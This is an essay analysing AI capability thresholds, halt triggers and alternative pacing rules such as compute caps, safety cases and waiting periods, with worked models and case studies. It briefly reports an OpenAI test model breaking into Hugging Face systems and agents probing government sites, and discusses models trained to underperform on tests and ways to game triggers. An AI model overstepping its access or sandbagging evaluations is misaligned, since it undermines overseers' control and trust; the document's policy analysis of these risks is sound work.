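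In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", and that its research organization used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, according to Fortune (2026). It is hard to tell from the existing definitions whether this reaches High, the lower self-improvement threshold, which is equivalent to giving every researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant. An intern sounds less capable than that engineer, but the amount of work the agents do sounds like more than one assistant could provide.

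### Four weeks from warning to release

Astra was the first test of OpenAI's halt clause. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.

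Read strictly, the 2025 framework called for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described slower development as a requirement of the framework. OpenAI could fairly reply that "cannot rule out" differs from "has reached", or that the new controls supplied the missing standard for safeguards, but both replies rely on OpenAI's own interpretation of a rule it had to follow.

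OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported a broader slowdown. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, though smaller ones went ahead. Many uses of Astra had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems.

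It is not clear how much of this the threshold caused. In July, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The August post gives both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down. OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), says the two-week pause followed the break-in and served to secure the company's training systems. The pause may therefore have been mostly a response to an accident.

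As a precaution, OpenAI now runs monitors that check a model's internal activity at every token, which adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes this as a fifth of the machine, which slightly overstates it because the figure covers only the monitored work.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run. In a post on 1 September, it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and said the safeguards were good enough for release. Astra was on sale two days later, four weeks after the first warning.

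The delay provided some protection. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests in a test of attempts to trick it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation modeled on the July incident, Sol targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI acknowledged that Astra had also become harder to monitor. The company initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

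OpenAI was also changing the framework itself. It had expected to revise it before any model reached the Critical threshold, but on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached it, the revision was not finished. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. There are good reasons to update rules written before anyone had seen such a model, but the timing meant that OpenAI settled the most important terms when it had a finished product waiting.

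### Pausing without a trigger

OpenAI paused training in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that this was the second pause in three months.

Outsiders have trouble checking a company's reasons for pausing. An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), reports that some people online wondered whether "paused for safety" might become a standard excuse for failed training runs. The article offers no evidence that this happened at OpenAI, and it describes commercial pressure that would make a pause costly. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% in a quarter, which disappointed some investors, while Anthropic's was considerably higher. Chief executive Sam Altman said that the August pause would affect later releases and that a new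 model was still coming soon.

Anthropic's restraint in late 2026 was also voluntary. Besides the six-week pretraining delay, it committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, during which it would not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Amodei has proposed making a longer waiting period law. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14 days throughout AI's takeover of AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

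Both effects are far larger than the one he attributes to the pretraining delay, even though that delay was three times as long. This is because a waiting period keeps every new model from helping to build the next, while the delay held up only one training run. But Anthropic has called its waiting period an experiment, so the larger estimates depend on much more than the company has promised.

Companies began all of these pauses after accidents or when they thought their security had fallen behind, not because a model had reached a fixed score. Voluntary pauses are worth having, but developers can end them whenever they choose.

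### What the record says about the two predictions

The first prediction was that developers would build up to a threshold and stop. No developer in this record is known to have deliberately kept a model below one. Claude Opus 4.6 was judged after training to be below a threshold, but there is no sign that Anthropic aimed for that result. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because crossing a threshold mostly led to safeguards that the companies could manage. Only OpenAI's Critical threshold explicitly required a halt, and only until the company decided that its protections were adequate.

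OpenAI also might not have been able to stop just short of that threshold if it had tried. It moved from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about six months. OpenAI did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, as reported by Constantin. A developer that can underestimate its models in this way would need a wide safety margin to be sure of staying under a limit.

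The second prediction is that developers would steer gains into abilities that no trigger measures. Evidence on this has to come from what the policies leave out. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, it dropped persuasion from the abilities it tracks. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to act alone for long periods, into a category for further research that has no High or Critical thresholds. OpenAI gave reasons for each change. It said, for example, that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and seemed to need a response from society as a whole. The revision increased the number of abilities that could improve without reaching a threshold, but it doesn't show that OpenAI then put more effort into them.

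The abilities that OpenAI does track kept improving quickly. When it first reported Astra's results, it described large advances in both coding and cybersecurity. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, these look like complementary tasks, since a model that is good at writing software will also tend to be good at finding flaws in software. A developer trying to stay under a limit on hacking might have to give up some of the coding ability its customers pay for.

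## What changes when crossing the line means a halt

AI companies have usually been willing to cross their own capability thresholds because crossing meant adding safeguards they could manage. A halt would be a far greater burden. In the earlier cases, though, the burden of crossing was only one of several things that determined how close a firm or state came to the line and what it did there.

### The seven cases compared

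The table shows how fully each case met the conditions for bunching and which responses followed: holding back, misreporting, shifting effort to something the threshold doesn't measure, or getting the line moved.

| Case | Line known in advance? | Control over the measured quantity | Cost of crossing | Main responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France's 50-employee rules | Yes | Close | Moderate, though economists dispute the amount | Misreporting, perhaps some shifting to machines and longer hours |
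| VAT and merger notification | Yes | Fair for turnover, close for a deal's price | High for firms selling to consumers; a review for merging rivals | Holding back (VAT), shifting to exempt deals (mergers) |
| Emissions rules | Yes | Poor for city air, close for cars | Fines, stricter rules or lost promotions | Misreporting (China), shifting (Japan), both (Europe) |
| Warship and uranium treaties | Yes | Close for uranium, less so for ships | Possible collapse of the agreement | Holding back (battleships, uranium), shifting (cruisers), misreporting (tonnage) |
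| AI chip export limits | Yes | Very close | Loss of sales in China | Shifting, later getting the line moved |
| Training-compute laws | Yes | Close | Low for a frontier developer | No visible bunching; lines moved in two US states |
| AI companies' own thresholds | In outline | Poor | Low, except at OpenAI's Critical level | Crossing with added safeguards, rewriting the rules |

Misreporting was most common where firms or states supplied their own figures and nobody routinely checked them against another source, as with French tax forms and naval tonnage. To land just below a line, they needed close control over the measured quantity, as Nvidia had with its chips. Shifting effort to something the rule didn't cover required only knowing what it left out.

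The Iran deal is the clearest example of how the consequences of crossing a limit affect the margin left below it. Iran stayed much further below the uranium limit than below the softer limit on heavy water.

Crossing a halt trigger would probably have consequences at least as serious as crossing the chip limits, and developers would probably control the measured quantity about as poorly as they do under their own thresholds. None of the seven cases combines such serious consequences with such poor control. The cases therefore suggest that developers would leave some margin below the trigger, but they don't show how much.

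### How wide a margin a developer would keep

A simple example with invented numbers shows what the margin depends on. Suppose a developer gains 1 unit from each point of capability and loses *L* units if it has to halt. It aims for a score with a margin of *m* points below the trigger, but the measured score misses that target by a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, so about two-thirds of scores land within *s* points of the target. If the error pushes the score past the trigger, the developer has to halt.

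Aiming one point higher gains the developer 1 unit but makes a halt more likely. Let *z* be the margin measured in standard deviations, so that *m* = *z* × *s*, and let φ(*z*) be the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. One more point then raises the chance of a halt by about φ(*z*)/*s*. The developer has the best margin when the extra expected loss equals the extra gain:

*L* × φ(*z*) / *s* = 1.

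If *L* is 100 and *s* is 5, φ(*z*) has to be 0.05, so *z* is about 2.04. The developer therefore aims 10.2 points below the trigger and has a 2.1% chance of crossing it by accident.

| Cost of a halt (*L*) | Test error (*s*) | Best margin | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 points | 0.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 10.2 points | 2.1% |
| 100 | 20 | 23.5 points | 12% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 14.8 points | 0.15% |

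A more precise test leads the developer to build closer to the trigger. When the test's error falls from 5 points to 1, the margin the developer leaves shrinks by almost three-quarters. Accidental crossings also become rarer, so precision helps if the regulator has set the trigger well below the dangerous level. If the regulator was relying on developers' own caution for the safety margin, a precise test would remove most of that margin.

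Making the penalty of a halt ten times as large widens the margin by less than half, because the chance of an error falls so quickly with its size that a few extra points of margin are enough protection.

A vaguer trigger widens the margin at first, but with *L* at 100, the margin peaks at about 24 points and then shrinks as the error grows. Once the error exceeds about 40 points, no margin satisfies the equation, because each extra point adds less than 1 unit of expected loss wherever the developer stands. The trigger then no longer deters the developer.

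Real capability tests are far from precise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the company's threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having passed, and notes that the exact answer matters less once the necessary protections are in place. If passing meant a halt, the exact answer would matter a great deal, and a developer would have reason to decide in the same uncertain case that its model had not passed.

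### When one developer's mistake halts everyone

A 2.1% risk looks small for one developer. But if ten developers each take it independently, the chance that at least one crosses is

1 − 0.979¹⁰ ≈ 19%.

The developers' errors may not be independent. If all ten use the same flawed test, the chance that at least one crosses the line is lower, but several may cross at once.

Suppose that in a shared halt, as in *Coordinated Pausing*, each of the ten developers loses 100 units when any one of them crosses the line. The group loses 1,000, but each developer chooses its margin based only on its own loss of 100. If each developer counted the whole group's loss, it would keep a margin of about 14.8 points instead of 10.2, and the chance that anyone crossed would be under 2%.

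A shared halt also gives each developer less reason to be careful, because another developer may trigger it anyway. When all ten take this into account, they settle on margins of about 9.5 points, and the chance that at least one crosses the line rises to 25%.

*Coordinated Pausing* also expects a shared halt to give developers a reason to share safety research, because they would want their rivals to pass the tests. This could offset some of the carelessness, particularly among a few companies that watch one another closely.

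Some developers might want a halt. A company that has fallen behind could use one to catch up, and *Coordinated Pausing* warns that a leader might dishonestly trigger one to hold back its competitors. For such a company *L* is negative, and it has no reason to keep a margin below the trigger.

### Rivalry, doubtful enforcement and sudden jumps

The calculation gives every point of capability the same value. In a close race, the few points that put a company ahead of its rivals may be worth much more than the others. If each point is worth 3 units instead of 1, with *L* at 100 and *s* at 5, the best margin falls to 7 points and the chance of crossing rises to 8%. Rivalry can also favor a wider margin. If only the company that crosses must stop, its rivals will overtake it, so the halt does it more harm.

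The calculation also assumes that crossing the line always leads to a halt. A developer that expects only a 50% chance of enforcement will act as if *L* were 50, keeping a margin of 8.3 points with a 4.8% chance of crossing. If it puts the chance of enforcement below about one in eight, the trigger doesn't restrain it at all.

Developers have some grounds to doubt that a halt would be enforced or last long. *Coordinated Pausing* points out that a company could break an agreement to pause and pay the penalty, and that a government friendly to industry might discourage its regulator from acting. OpenAI put Astra on sale within days of confirming that it had reached the company's Critical threshold. A developer that expected a legal halt to be as brief would put *L* quite low.

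Finally, in the calculation, a developer can adjust its distance from the trigger in small increments, but capability can increase in large steps. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a "striking leap" in scores on many benchmarks.

Suppose a developer is 25 points below the trigger, and its next model will gain either 10 points or 40. If the two are equally likely, the expected gain is 25 units and the expected loss is 50, so the developer should stay where it is. Its margin is then much wider than the 10 points it would have chosen if it could move in small steps. If the larger jump has only a one-in-ten chance, the expected gain is 13 units and the expected loss is 10, so the developer goes ahead and takes a 10% risk of crossing, about five times the risk in the basic calculation. Sudden jumps would blur any bunching, but they could make accidental crossings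 more common.

A halt could lead to another jump in AI capabilities when it ends. *Coordinated Pausing* describes how developers limited to small models during a pause could use the time to improve their methods. When they regained access to more computing power, all those improvements would take effect together.

### Experiments with known and uncertain thresholds

A regulator decides where to set a trigger, but nobody knows the level at which AI would cause a catastrophe, and everyone would suffer if a developer passed that level. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied a game with this structure. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the players.

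The 400 players were students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten poker chips at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. But if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, though neither was binding.

Eight of the ten groups that knew the threshold avoided the loss. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them suffered the loss. With the loss fixed at €15, the uncertain threshold cut the average purchase from 151 chips to 77, even though players proposed higher targets.

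If the threshold is 150 and the other nine members buy 15 chips each, a player who buys 10 instead of 15 saves €4.75, after subtracting the lost 5-cent payments, but loses €15. If the threshold could instead be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of losing the €15 by only one percentage point. The chip costs the buyer €1 and returns 20 cents, 15 from the lower risk and 5 from the payment. It is worth €2 to the whole group, so all ten would be better off if everyone kept buying, but each player gains by leaving the buying to the others.

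Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty a group should be able to tolerate. An expensive chip is worth buying for selfish reasons only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

loss / (price of a chip − buyer's own payment) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips.

They compared five ranges, all centered on 150, with ten groups for each.

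| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Cooperation broke down between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the formula predicts. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups. If so, the later paper's new evidence is the results for the three ranges in between.

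These results weaken the case for vague triggers. In the single-developer calculation, moderate vagueness made the developer stay further from the line because it bore the whole penalty for crossing. In the experiments, every member shared the loss, and uncertainty made each member's restraint seem to make little difference. A partly secret trigger might therefore work well if only the developer that crosses has to halt, but a halt that binds everyone gives each developer more reason to rely on the others to hold back.

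A few students playing once for €15 are limited evidence of how companies with billions at stake would behave. Developers also deal with one another repeatedly and can see what their rivals release, which may make cooperation easier. They differ in size, while the players were all in the same position. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites evidence that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

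### Raising one ability without another

The second prediction depends on whether developers can improve some abilities while holding others back. Judging by test scores, this would be hard. Epoch AI compared how benchmarks rank AI models and found a typical correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings.

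*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 language models on ten benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for 75% of the variation in their scores. Earlier studies reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) found average correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 between tests.

Part of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones, which are better at almost everything. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analyzed shorter periods separately. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024, when developers began to specialize in reasoning. The later group had just four models, so the decline could easily be chance, as Krakauer acknowledges.

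Correlations also can't show why abilities rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. There may be one deep ability behind all the scores, so that improving it improves everything, or there may be many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way, but a halt trigger would work differently. A limit on hacking would hold back everything else if there is one deep ability, but if there are many, a developer could stop working on hacking and carry on with the rest.

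Epoch AI found a little evidence for separate abilities. After it removed the general factor, which explained about half of the variation in its data, a weaker pattern remained, in which some models were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The models that fit this pattern best were all versions of Claude, and the pattern matches Anthropic's known priorities, but it was only borderline significant.

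Experiments that remove one ability are more informative. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models knew little about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. Further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed mostly failed to restore the missing knowledge.

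But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt or if the models found it with a search tool. A developer could therefore pass a test with search turned off and then sell the same model with search turned on.

Developers can also restore what they have left out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, though an outsider would find this expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes another method, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters that the developer can delete before release. One training run then produces two models, one with the ability and one without. Both papers describe a legitimate use for this, in which trusted users could have the fuller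 version. But if a trigger applied only to released models, a developer could keep the more dangerous version for its own use.

Hacking seems harder to separate out than biological knowledge because it relies on general programming skill. Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), but the model still became substantially better at them as its general capabilities improved. ITPro reports that Anthropic had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities" when training an earlier model, Opus 4.7.

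Opus 5 improved more at some parts of hacking than at others. Quartz (2026) reports that in one of Anthropic's tests it found security flaws 79.4% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers stronger at hacking. But Opus 5 turned flaws into working attacks in only 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. On many other evaluations, Anthropic found the two models comparable, with Opus 5 sometimes ahead. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and the models may differ in many ways besides their cybersecurity training, but the results suggest that a developer can hold back one dangerous skill without giving up much of what its customers want.

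The effect of a trigger would depend on which skill it measured. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would have scored nearly the same on a trigger that measured finding flaws, and a developer could have stayed below it only by giving up valuable coding ability. A trigger based on producing working attacks would have left plenty of room to improve Opus 5 at everything else.

Leaving room of this kind is fine if the regulator wants to prevent working attacks, because the developer has avoided building a model that can produce them. It becomes a problem when the measured skill is meant to stand in for dangers that nobody tests. A developer could then keep the hacking score low while the model became better at, for example, manipulating people, an ability that OpenAI's framework no longer tracks.

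### Pausing at the trigger or earlier

If developers would build close to a trigger and could avoid part of what it measures, an earlier and simpler stop might be safer. Participants in a 2023 online debate about pausing AI disagreed about this. One argued for a conditional halt, in which a company might, for example, have to pause once its model could perform, with 80% reliability, 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive on its own.

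On this view, waiting has several advantages. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study when the halt came. Clearer evidence of danger would make people more willing to pause, and perhaps for longer. A conditional halt would also attract wider support, because nobody would have to stop anything they were already doing.

The contributor conceded that an unconditional pause would be harder to game, since it has fewer parts to manipulate, and that this could matter a lot in the longer run. But he did not expect the leading companies to game a conditional halt soon, because they seemed to care at least somewhat about safety. His evidence included OpenAI's Superalignment project, which committed the company to researching how to control AI much more capable than people.

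No law has yet imposed a halt, so nobody has tested this expectation directly. The companies' record supports it only in part. They declared models over the line early when they could bear the consequences, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone once it judged that doing so would put it at too great a competitive disadvantage.

Caring about safety might not prevent bunching. Without cheating or hiding anything, the developer in the calculation builds to within 10 points of the trigger because another point is worth having and the risk looks small. A company that believes its model is safe below the trigger has good reason to build close to it.

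Critics of conditional halts doubt that the extra capability would help safety research much. They argue that researchers might learn little more from a model just below the trigger than from one built a year or two earlier, while the safety margin would be much smaller. They also ask what a company should do if it sees a 10% chance that its next, much larger model will cross the line. In the calculation, the developer would go ahead if it expected to gain more than 10 points.

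Work done during the halt could use up a small margin as well. *Coordinated Pausing* notes that some safety techniques, such as training models on human feedback, also make them more capable. If safety research added 1 point a year, a developer that stopped 2.7 points below the trigger would reach it in less than three years, while one that stopped 30 points below would take 30 years.

Supporters of conditional halts reply that the trigger can be sensitive enough to leave a wide margin, and that regulators can keep testing models during a halt and tighten the limits if necessary. This largely answers the worry about margins, but a sensitive trigger loses some of the advantages of waiting, because it stops work when there are less capable models to study and less evidence of danger to persuade the public. If current models have already passed the trigger, companies do have to give up something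 they are doing. This is probably already the case in cybersecurity, where a trigger set well below OpenAI's Critical threshold would have stopped Astra's development.

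## Rules meant to keep developers away from the line

A halt trigger set far enough from the danger can be safe even if every developer builds right up to it. But it can fail if developers turn to abilities it doesn't measure. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 address these problems, some without using a capability trigger.

### Setting the trigger by breakout time

A proposal published in September 2026 measures the distance to dangerous AI in time, an approach borrowed from the Iran deal. It would limit AI capability so that a skilled, well-resourced team would still need two to three years to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, meaning models that can improve themselves without human help or enable a biological attack.

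The proposal's main argument is that AI models increasingly help to build their successors. Better models make researchers faster, so the last gains in capability before a model becomes dangerous take less time than earlier gains of the same size. Uranium is different, because having half the material for a bomb doesn't speed up enrichment of the other half.

Suppose danger begins at 100 points on some scale, and each 20 points takes half as long as the 20 before. Going from 40 to 60 takes 24 months, from 60 to 80 takes 12, and from 80 to 100 takes 6. A trigger at 80 points would leave a fifth of the scale but only six months before danger begins. To leave one year, the trigger would have to be at about 68 points; for two years, about 54; and for three years, about 44.

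Having many developers just below a high trigger is a hazard even if none of them crosses it, because any of them could break the agreement and reach dangerous capabilities before others had time to respond.

The two-to-three-year target allows for error. The author would rather aim for three years and get one than aim for one year and get four months. Regulators could also lengthen the breakout time by allowing each developer fewer chips, and they could lower the limit. If a leaked method made training 20% more efficient, regulators could order developers to destroy their best permitted model and fall back on the previous one.

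This approach makes bunching less dangerous without trying to prevent it. A limit that can fall might also discourage developers from building right up to it, since a lower limit would catch their best models first. But a similar threat over chip exports did not deter Nvidia.

The main difficulty is that breakout time depends on a forecast. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and count its centrifuges, but nobody can measure how much the next AI model will speed up research. The author guesses that full self-improvement is only one or two years away at the current pace. The plan would also destroy some existing models, including GPT-6, which companies would probably resist more than a halt to future work. It also depends on a ban on research into more efficient algorithms, which would keep shortening breakout time.

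### Averages, checklists and private tests

Regulators could respond to shifting by measuring more abilities, for example with the partly private index that AI Futures Project suggests. A company might still train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. To detect this, auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks and see whether hidden ability appeared. They could also have AI systems search the company's research for signs that the company had taught the model to underperform.

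A single index can conceal one dangerous ability when a model's other abilities are weaker. If the index averages five tests and the limit is 60, a model that scores 90 on hacking and 52.5 on each of the other four is at the limit, as is a model that scores 60 on all five.

Separate limits for each test would stop this, but *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) shows that they create a different loophole. The paper studies a regulator who sees only test results and wants companies that break the rule to stay out of the market and all others to stay in. The regulator charges an entry fee and offers licenses under which how much a company can earn depends on its results. The licenses are meant to ensure that a company that knows its model breaks the rule expects to earn no more than the fee.

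Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can work perfectly only if every random mixture of prohibited models is also prohibited. A further technical condition applies to models exactly at the boundary. A checklist of separate limits usually fails the first condition.

Suppose a rule prohibits any AI system that completes 60% or more of the tasks on either a hacking test or a biology test. One model completes 80% of the hacking tasks and 20% of the biology tasks, and another does the reverse. Each breaks the rule. But if a developer combines them into one system that sends each request to one of the two models at random, the system will score 50% on both tests and pass, even though neither model is any safer.

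The regulator could close the loophole by prohibiting all such mixtures. In this example, that means prohibiting any model whose two scores add up to 60 or more. A model that scored 40% on each test would then be illegal, although it meets both limits.

A limit on an average doesn't have this problem, because mixing models over the limit gives a result that is also over it. Regulators therefore have to choose between an average, which lets developers trade one ability for another, and separate limits, which developers can get around by mixing models. Auditors with access to a company's systems could avoid this choice by testing each model separately, but Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator has no such access.

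The licenses also influence a company only through what it can earn in the market, so a company that used a dangerous model only for its own research would not need a license. Even a combination of tests will miss a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

### Limiting the computing power for research

Another approach is to limit the computing power used to develop AI instead of the capabilities of the resulting models. AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that companies be required to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable. The rule would set no capability threshold for developers to stop just below.

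Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so the regulator would not have to judge whether each project is really about safety. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would bear the whole cost, while its competitors would also benefit. The group would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the publication rules worked.

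Companies might also try to keep some research from being counted, for example by having a customer generate training data and send it back. The proposal would therefore forbid them from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, and auditors inside the companies would check compliance.

Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a later version from the same group in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would log every computing job, classify it by whether it improves capabilities, and publish the totals after an independent audit. Capabilities research could take up at most 15% of a company's compute. In their example, a company uses 64% for capabilities research before the cap and 19% for serving customers. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year the "intelligence explosion", the very rapid progress they expect once AI automates AI research.

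Progress would probably slow by less than the cut in computing power. According to one estimate, a company with a tenth of the computing power for research would take about six times as long to get through this period (plausibly 3.5 to 8 times). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a simple model in which halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But the model excludes the case that worries many people most, in which AI improves itself rapidly without more chips.

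The 15% cap is also a threshold, and most companies would presumably use their full allowance. Using the full allowance matters less than bunching below a capability trigger, because the cap is meant to slow everyone down and the danger does not suddenly increase at 16%.

Full logs and outside auditors should make it hard to hide a computing job, but they leave room for argument about what the job was for. Larsen and Dean admit that they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities research, and a company at its cap would gain by describing an experiment as safety work.

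Safety research can also take its computing power from customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) examines this option in an economic model, where it leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early lowers it to 51% in the baseline case. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research did at most one percentage point better. A 70% minimum for customers would restrict this option. In the model, which source is better for customers depends on how much they would gain from getting more advanced AI sooner.

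### Compute caps or safety cases

Amodei wants government to be able to block models when safety has not kept pace with capability. Government could judge this using a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. In August, AI Futures Project described a version in which independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The government might cap that risk at, say, 1% a month.

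That ceiling is very high. If three companies each ran a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, the chance of one occurring would reach 40% in about 17 months. The group considers the ceiling an improvement because, in the same example, the risk without regulation is 75%.

At that time, the group thought a well-run system of safety cases would be better than fixed compute shares. Fixed shares gain most of their extra time while models are still fairly weak, when it is less valuable. Unlike a compute share, a risk ceiling also rewards companies for withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer design.

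It questioned whether anyone could run the system well. The system would need competent assessors whom the government took seriously, and companies would press them to find their models safe. A government could also use the assessors' subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares, by contrast, apply equally to every company, and a breach is easier to prove. The system might also do little for long-term safety research, since it rewards companies mainly for keeping near-term risk low.

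By December the group had come to favor compute caps. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on this point and links to the group's post "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now".

Evidence from other thresholds supports this choice for now. A risk ceiling is itself a threshold, and a company close to it could get under it by persuading the assessors, without changing what it does. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much an assessment of this kind can depend on the procedure used.

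### Waiting before a model can help build the next

Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period. Amodei would make the wait a legal requirement and lengthen it to 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could later extend it substantially. AI Futures Project had earlier suggested that companies wait at least nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research.

Lifland estimates that Amodei's 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

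| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and a 60-day wait would add about four months. The two sets of estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model that AI Futures Project built.

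Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", which creates another line to stay below. If the wait applied only to models at least 5 points better than the last one, a company could improve its models by 4 points at a time and never have to wait.

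annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, has a rule that would prevent this. It compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait. If that model scored 100, the company could use a model scoring 104 immediately, but its next model, at 108, would have to wait.

Under this plan, a developer files a digital fingerprint of each version of a model with an auditor. During a waiting period, the developer can keep training that version but can use it only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. Blocking it would also let improvements in method accumulate during the wait and take effect together afterward.

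A waiting period gives developers much less reason to bunch below the line than a halt does, because crossing it delays them by a known number of days. The wait also has more effect when AI greatly speeds up research, since using an older model is then a bigger handicap. According to AI Futures Project, this might make a waiting period acceptable to people who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly, because they would expect it to be a small burden. But the wait ends on schedule whether or not the testers have found a problem, so someone still needs the power to stop an unsafe model.

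### Duties that rise gradually

Bunching is strongest when crossing the threshold triggers the whole burden at once. The firm in the earlier example gains 5,000 a year from each extra worker but stops at 49 to avoid a yearly cost of 20,000. If the law instead charged 2,000 a year for each worker above 49, the firm would still gain 3,000 by hiring the fiftieth and would have no reason to stop at 49.

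*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies this idea by proposing a tax on the computing power that companies use for research, with a rate that rises with the amount used. Companies value extra computing power differently, so they would stop at different points instead of gathering at one.

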